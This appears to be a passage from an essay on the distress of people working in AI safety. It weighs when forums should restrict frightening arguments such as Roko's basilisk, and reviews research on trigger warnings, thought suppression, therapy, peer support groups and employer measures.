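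The break-even point depends heavily on the share of readers harmed. If a famous ban drew 200,000 readers to the banned idea but only 0.005% of them were harmed, it would harm ten people, the same number as a quiet ban. LessWrong's ban may likewise have brought the basilisk many more readers without increasing the total harm, if the new readers were hard enough to frighten.

The last row of the table matters because moderators usually have more than two options. The quiet ban is better than doing nothing but slightly worse than the rebuttal, which also lets the discussion continue. This comparison holds only if a good rebuttal exists and readers believe it.

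Moderators should also subtract the value of the discussion they stop:

net benefit of a ban = harm without it − harm with it − value of the lost discussion

The last term can be expressed in the same units as the others, as the number of people whose distress would be just worth accepting to have the discussion. The quiet ban prevents harm to ten people. If the post only retells an old horror story, the lost discussion might be worth one person's distress, and the ban passes. If the post shows how a proposed training method could produce an AI that threatens people, the discussion might be worth 50, and the ban fails by a wide margin. The choice of number is partly a moral judgement. EA Forum's *Information hazard* observes that the right amount of suppression depends on whether one thinks knowledge is good in itself or restricting people's liberty is wrong, as well as on what suppression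 would achieve.

### What passes the test

Restriction is easiest when a moderator or writer can remove the harmful material and keep the argument. A graphic account of torture in a paper about s-risks may frighten readers without changing the conclusion, so the author can cut it or move it to a separate page. People can still discuss the subject, and few will look for the missing paragraph. The voluntary guidelines work well in these cases for the same reasons.

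Restrictions on how people treat each other can also be justified. If someone keeps sending torture scenarios to a person who has asked them to stop, moderators can intervene regardless of their own view of the scenarios. A group house can ban talk of extinction after ten at night. Each rule protects particular people from something they didn't want, and anyone who wants the discussion can still have it at another time or place.

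The field's central arguments do not meet the test for restriction. They include the claim that AI could cause human extinction, forecasts of when it might do so, and explanations of how an AI could come to harm people deliberately. Some of these arguments distress people, but they are too widely known for a forum to hide, and discussing them is valuable because policy and research depend on whether they are true. Famous arguments with known flaws, such as Roko's basilisk, also fail the test, because a ban would hide the flaws much more effectively than the argument.

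The case for restricting criticism of a research group should be rejected almost automatically when the group's own members moderate the discussion. The criticism may upset people who work there, but the moderators have an obvious interest in exaggerating the harm.

It is harder to decide whether to restrict a new and frightening argument that nobody can yet answer. A temporary restriction makes most sense here, because few people have seen the argument and a delay does little harm. The author could show it to three volunteers who know roughly what they are agreeing to read, and let them decide by majority whether to restrict it. They might have a month to look for a flaw, and if they found one, the author would publish the argument and their reply together. If they find no flaw, they should ask whether the argument gives readers something to do besides worry. An unanswered argument that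 a certain AI design is dangerous should go to the people who could change the design, even if it worries them.

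## What warnings, thought suppression and support achieve

Restricting discussion cannot protect people who have to read a frightening argument because they might be able to do something about it. Without restricting discussion, an author can put a warning at the top, a friend can advise the reader to put the argument out of her mind after work, and an employer can pay for a therapist. Psychologists have tested warnings and thought suppression in experiments, mostly on people who have nothing to do with AI. The evidence on support comes largely from surveys and from the people who provide it.

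### Content warnings

A content warning, or trigger warning, tells people that upcoming material may upset them, so that they can prepare for it or avoid it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the experiments on whether these warnings work. *Caution*, a news article from the Association for Psychological Science (APS), gives the number of studies behind each result.

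| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Distress after seeing the material | 9 | None |
| Anxiety before seeing it | 5 | Increased |
| Avoiding the material | 5 | Little or none |
| Understanding a text | 3 | None |

Bridgland and colleagues describe the findings on avoidance as mixed, because warnings sometimes attracted people to the material. BPS's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* describes one experiment in which participants choosing between articles were more likely to pick the ones with warnings.

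Fewer people seem to avoid material after a warning than students expect. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material, and 71% thought it would lead others to. *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (Flinders University, 2025) describes a study in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning looked anyway, mostly out of curiosity. The diaries can't show how many would have looked without a warning, and the few who turned away may be the people warnings are meant for.

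Newer studies have tried to improve the warnings. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) reports that wording affects how people respond to distressing material, but that the warnings still don't reduce distress. *How to Design a Trigger Warning* (Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, concludes from two studies that warnings work best when they specify the content and describe the emotions it may cause.

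Telling people how to manage their emotions looks more promising. *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* taught participants to distract themselves or to think about an image in a less upsetting way, then showed them negative images behind warning screens. Adding such instructions to the screens reduced distress. Bridgland still uses warnings in her classes, but she tells students that a warning won't change how they react and encourages them to do something about their reactions.

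These experiments measure people's feelings around the time they see a short text, picture or film, often about violence or abuse. A researcher who lies awake for weeks over an argument about extinction has a different problem, and she already knows what her field is about. Still, the results suggest that an ominous warning on something like Roko's basilisk would be a mistake, since it would probably make readers more anxious and more curious. A plain note such as "the next two paragraphs describe torture, and the argument doesn't depend on them" is better, because it gives readers a reason and a way to skip them. Such a note is justified because readers are entitled to choose, whether or not it makes anyone feel better.

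The way a group leader introduces a subject may matter more than a formal warning. Flinders University's *Trigger warnings fall flat, but safe spaces build trust in the classroom* (2025) reports a study in which 738 American students watched a short lecture related to trauma. Students whose instructor called the class a safe space felt more comfortable and trusted the instructor more, while a trigger warning didn't seem to help. A worried fellow is more likely to mention her fears to someone she trusts, though more trust doesn't necessarily mean less distress.

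### Trying not to think about it

Advice to stop thinking about a subject has a bad reputation, mainly because of an experiment reported in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987). Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students to say whatever came into their heads for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. On average, the bear came up more than once a minute. When the students were then told to think about the bear, they did so more often than students who had been allowed to think about it from the start. Psychologists call this increase a rebound.

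Wegner later proposed an explanation for the rebound in which suppression involves two mental processes. One looks for something else to think about, which takes effort. The other keeps checking whether the unwanted thought has come back, which keeps that thought easy to bring to mind. When the person gets tired or stops trying, the checking continues and the thought returns. Having a specific thing to think about instead seems to help. In a second experiment, students who thought of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind had a smaller rebound.

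Later reviews supported part of this account. A 2001 review by Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, also titled *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, combined 28 controlled studies. It found a small to moderate rebound after suppression, but no general increase in the thought during it. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) combined 31 studies and also found a rebound. It found that suppression could backfire immediately if people had to do another demanding task at the same time, as they do when they try not to think about extinction while working on alignment.

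A trial by Zulkayda Mamat and Michael Anderson, *Improving Mental Health by Training the Suppression of Unwanted Thoughts* (2023), found nearly the opposite. They trained 120 adults in 16 countries online for three days during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants listed things they feared might happen to them, along with neutral events, and chose a cue word for each. In the training, they repeatedly looked at a cue, briefly acknowledged the event and then stopped themselves from picturing it, without replacing it with another thought. Sixty-one people practised on their fears and the other 59 on neutral events.

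The suppressed fears didn't rebound. People remembered them less well and found them less vivid and frightening. After training, participants reported less anxiety and depression, and the improvement in depression was still present three months later. The most anxious people, and those with the most post-traumatic stress from the pandemic, benefited most.

The two kinds of experiment differ enough that both results could be right. Wegner's students had no cue, so they had to keep checking for the bear, which the bell task also required. Mamat and Anderson's participants knew when a thought was coming and practised stopping it for a few seconds at a time. Wegner counted how often people thought of a bear after he had told them to think about it, whereas Mamat and Anderson asked how upsetting the fears had become. But theirs is one fairly small trial, and participants may have expected the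 training to help.

Suppose that whenever Helen reads the word "timelines", she pictures her sister dying. Suppression training might weaken this image because it is specific and has a cue. The trial gives no reason to think she could stop thinking about AI altogether, and her job provides cues all day. Suppression also made people's memories of their fears less detailed, which could be a problem for Helen because she has to remember how an AI's training might go wrong. The trial gives some support to the idea that a researcher could learn not to picture the catastrophe and still analyse it, but it didn't test this.

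When a moderator or senior colleague tells people not to think about an idea, the instruction is much closer to the white bear one. The people told this get no training, and they have to keep checking whether their thoughts are getting near the forbidden subject. Yudkowsky gave Roko this kind of order.

Avoiding unnecessary reminders is easier than suppressing thoughts. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours about a friend who flies regularly despite being terrified of it. Before each trip, the friend keeps checking the weather, and he cancels if it looks doubtful. He never learns that flying is safe, only that it is safe if he checks constantly. Greenberg thinks people who read every alarming post about AI are doing something similar. He guessed that at least 97% of the time, they are only reminded of a danger they already knew about. He reads one news story a day, and he suggests that people who work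 on AI choose a few reliable sources and ignore the rest. This takes little effort to try, and people can stop looking because they know they will hear about anything important.

### Therapy for a fear the client thinks is justified

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) often asks anxious people to weigh the evidence for what they fear. If Helen worries that a friend who hasn't texted back no longer likes her, listing the evidence on both sides may show her that this is unlikely. Greenberg thinks the same exercise is "really unhelpful" for people who fear an existential risk, because they have usually thought a lot about the evidence and concluded that the danger is real. When a therapist asks them to weigh it again, they only reach the same conclusion, and they may hear the request as a polite way of telling them they are wrong.

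Greenberg's objection applies to a client's central fear but not to every belief the client may have attached to it. Greenberg himself says anyone certain of doom is overconfident. A therapist can ask for evidence that one evening off makes extinction more likely without disputing that extinction is possible. Someone afraid of Roko's basilisk may also benefit a good deal from examining the argument, because it is a bad one.

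Greenberg suggests asking how much of the central fear would be useful. He borrows a thought experiment from the psychologist David Burns, in which the client sets a magic dial that controls her emotions. Burns found that patients sometimes resisted therapy because they thought the therapist wanted to turn their fear down to zero. Greenberg's interviewer, Rodriguez, had been inclined to see strong fear as the correct response to such large risks. When he asked about the dial, she said she would turn her fear way down, but not to zero. The question works because the size of a danger doesn't determine how much fear helps a person deal with it.

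Greenberg also recommends acceptance without giving up. He compares this to a patient who will probably die within a year but could improve her chances with treatment. She can stop telling herself that this can't be happening and still do everything the doctors suggest. In his view, a patient in denial may neglect the treatment and will have to keep fighting off the thought of death. Mamat and Anderson's results give some reason to doubt his opinion that denied thoughts keep returning. However, their participants weren't in denial, because they acknowledged each fear before they stopped picturing it.

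For hopelessness, he suggests behavioural activation, an established treatment for depression. A depressed person lists activities she used to enjoy, such as walking with a friend, and predicts how much she will enjoy each one now. She then does them and compares the results with her predictions. People usually enjoy the activities more than they expected, and they can do them without first settling whether humanity will survive.

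Rodriguez consulted a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks, and she reported more of their observations than their advice. They described clients in a constant low-level state of emergency, clients who alternated between frantic work and collapse, and some who could no longer relate to close friends because they disagreed about, for example, whether it was acceptable to work for an AI company. Hannah Boettcher, a therapist whom Rodriguez had interviewed earlier, addressed the guilt. She said she struggled with the belief that any unused capacity is a moral error, but that people who leave none unused need longer breaks later. She recommended self-compassion, which she described as keeping one's standards but treating oneself kindly while trying to meet them.

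Boettcher put the average effect of psychotherapy at about 0.8 standard deviations compared with no treatment, which would leave the average treated person better off than about 79% of untreated people. A commenter thought the figure was too high and cited a review of meta-analyses on depression. The average effect there was 0.56, or 0.45 when the meta-analyses included only studies with a low risk of bias. An effect of 0.45 would still be worthwhile, putting the average treated person ahead of about 67% of untreated people. But most people in Greenberg's survey didn't seem to have a disorder, and researchers who are only strained have less room to improve.

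According to Boettcher, whether clients trust their therapist, feel understood and expect the treatment to help predicts results better than the type of therapy does. This is the best argument for therapists who know AI alignment research. A client who has to spend sessions explaining why her fears aren't delusional may not feel understood. The therapist doesn't have to share her predictions about AI, though, and one from outside the field may be better at noticing that her employer's demands are unreasonable.

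It isn't clear that such therapists are scarce. One coach pointed out that a directory for effective altruists lists 80 providers. Yet in nearly five years only about a dozen people from the movement had contacted this coach outside conferences, and fewer than half became clients. Someone else who had looked for a therapist didn't find the directories very useful. Employers might therefore achieve more by helping staff find a suitable therapist and paying for the first few sessions than by training new specialists.

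In Greenberg's survey, therapy, medication and talking to friends or family were the approaches that people who had tried them were most likely to name as the most helpful. This is weak evidence because people who gave up on a treatment early may have forgotten it or left the field, but it agrees with the research on therapy.

### Peer groups and the claim of extra hours

Rethink Wellbeing runs free courses in which small groups of peers practise CBT. Its operations lead wrote in 2026 that earlier groups suggested the support could "potentially" add 4 to 8 productive hours a week. The organisation had already advertised a gain of six hours in the title of an announcement. Both are the provider's own figures for ambitious altruists in general, not for people in AI safety. The operations lead didn't say how the hours were measured or mention a comparison group.

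A comparison group matters because people tend to sign up for help when they are doing badly. Suppose Helen usually manages 35 productive hours a week. She joins a course during a bad month, when she manages 29, and is back to 35 two months later. She might have gained those six hours without the course. If people on a waiting list gained four hours over the same period, the estimated effect of the course would be only two hours. Participants who are grateful for a free course may also overestimate their improvement.

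Rethink Wellbeing planned a course starting around November 2026, with people in AI safety as one of its main audiences, and it could test the course's effect fairly cheaply. It could randomly choose half of the applicants to start then and have the other half start a few months later, comparing the two groups just before the second group began. Asking everyone to record their hours worked and tasks finished each day would be better than asking them at the end how much they had improved.

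Even if the course adds no hours, it may make people less lonely. A forum commenter from another safety-critical industry described a different kind of group, in which people responsible for the same problem at several companies met regularly to work on it while respecting commercial secrets. The meetings weren't meant as emotional support, but they made the commenter feel less alone with the problem. Alignment researchers who would never join a support group might join a working group like this.

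Greenberg's advice for talking to sceptical friends and family could also help people who can't discuss their work. He suggests describing the experience instead of arguing about the facts. Helen can tell her mother that she has to think about frightening things all day and finds it hard. Her mother can sympathise without believing anything about superintelligence, and Helen doesn't have to reveal any secrets.

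Peer groups can harm their members, a risk that therapy with an outsider mostly avoids. At Leverage, some conversations meant to help people became a way of breaking them down. Groups are safer if members can leave without losing their job or home, and if nobody in the group decides who gets hired. Respondents to Greenberg's survey also advised newcomers to keep friends outside the field, because a group of colleagues offers little break from it.

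### What employers can do

Researchers in other fields also work with distressing material. *Understanding and supporting the mental health and professional quality of life* (Bennett, Di Cara and Winstone, 2025) surveyed 254 mental health researchers at British universities, some of whom read graphic case reports or interview people who have harmed themselves. The survey asked the researchers what support they had received and what support they would like.

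| Support | Had received it | Wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal well-being plan | 4% | 41% |
| Debrief at the end of a project | 11% | 35% |
| Training on challenging topics | 24% | 48% |
| Regular one-to-one debriefs | 19% | 39% |
| Team debriefs | 22% | 39% |
| Limits on time spent on traumatic cases | 6% | 23% |
| Clinical supervision | 13% | 23% |

Wanting support doesn't show that it works. Bennett and colleagues expected researchers trained in reflective practice or in managing their own well-being to have less secondary traumatic stress (PTSD-like symptoms that come from other people's traumas), but found no evidence of this. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10, untrained researchers scored only 0.8 points higher, with a plausible range from about 2 points lower to 4 points higher. Trained researchers scored about 4 points higher on satisfaction with their work, though people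 who enjoy their work may be keener to take such training. The University of Bristol's *Do no harm*, which sets out recommendations from the study, still says that training should be available to everyone. That may be sensible, but the study gives more support to asking people what they need than to any particular course.

Other differences were clearer. Researchers who had experienced a mental health condition scored about 6 points higher on traumatic stress than those who had not. Those who used qualitative methods, such as interviews, also scored about 6 points higher than those who used only quantitative methods. The second result suggests that detailed individual stories distress researchers more than statistics about the same subject. If so, an alignment group could limit the time anyone spends on vivid scenarios or disturbing transcripts, just as red-teaming groups could divide their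 worst material among members. But only 35 respondents used no qualitative methods, and people who choose interviews may differ in other ways.

Researchers without permanent contracts didn't have clearly higher traumatic stress or burnout. This counts somewhat against the theory that insecure jobs cause most of the distress in alignment research. However, some people worn out by short contracts may already have left, and a single survey can't establish a cause.

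Of the 177 researchers with experience of writing a mental health grant application, 154 had never included the cost of support, most often because they hadn't thought of it. Fewer than 5% of the 154 considered support unnecessary. An alignment funder could remind applicants by adding a line for support to the application form.

Employers also influence how much people work. Greenberg thinks people in the field sometimes compete to work hardest, and Rodriguez admitted that she wanted her manager to see her as a good student. A manager who praises someone for answering messages at midnight encourages this competition, whatever the official policy on holidays. Respondents to Greenberg's survey advised people to act on early signs, such as poor sleep or waking up stressed every day, and a manager who regularly talks with staff is well placed to ask about them.

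### Which measure fits which cause

| Likely cause of the distress | Measure that could address it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A bad argument | A rebuttal, or weighing the evidence with a therapist | Doesn't help if the argument is good |
| A real danger that the person can't stop picturing | Acceptance, or training to suppress specific images | Only one trial of the training, and not with researchers |
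| Constant alarming news | A few chosen sources, read at set times | Relies on self-control |
| Guilt about resting | Therapy, and managers who don't reward overwork | Some people accept the strict moral view behind the guilt |
| Secrecy or isolation | A confidential adviser, peer groups, friends outside the field | Peers can become another source of pressure |
| Disturbing transcripts or images | Limits on exposure, and debriefs | Popular with researchers, but little tested |
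| Short grants | Longer grants | Expensive, and the Bristol study found no clear link with burnout |
| An existing disorder | Ordinary psychiatric care | Friends may mistake the illness for concern about AI |

Content warnings can help a person decide what to read, but they aren't in the table because they don't remove any of these causes.

Support that doesn't address the cause of someone's distress can do harm as well as waste money. If a researcher can't sleep because her grant ends in six weeks, offering her a course on managing anxiety implies that the problem is her reaction. She may then blame herself when the course doesn't work, while the funder believes it has dealt with the matter.

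Persuading people to change careers leaves some of them worse off. One person who left a job they loved for work in effective altruism became unproductive and miserable for years, and later wrote that they would pay about a third of their net worth to undo the move. They had found the arguments for leaving convincing and had overridden their own sense that the work was bad for them. They wished organisers had encouraged them to keep their job and try a side project first. An alignment fellowship could let applicants with stable jobs take part in the evenings for a few months before they resign.
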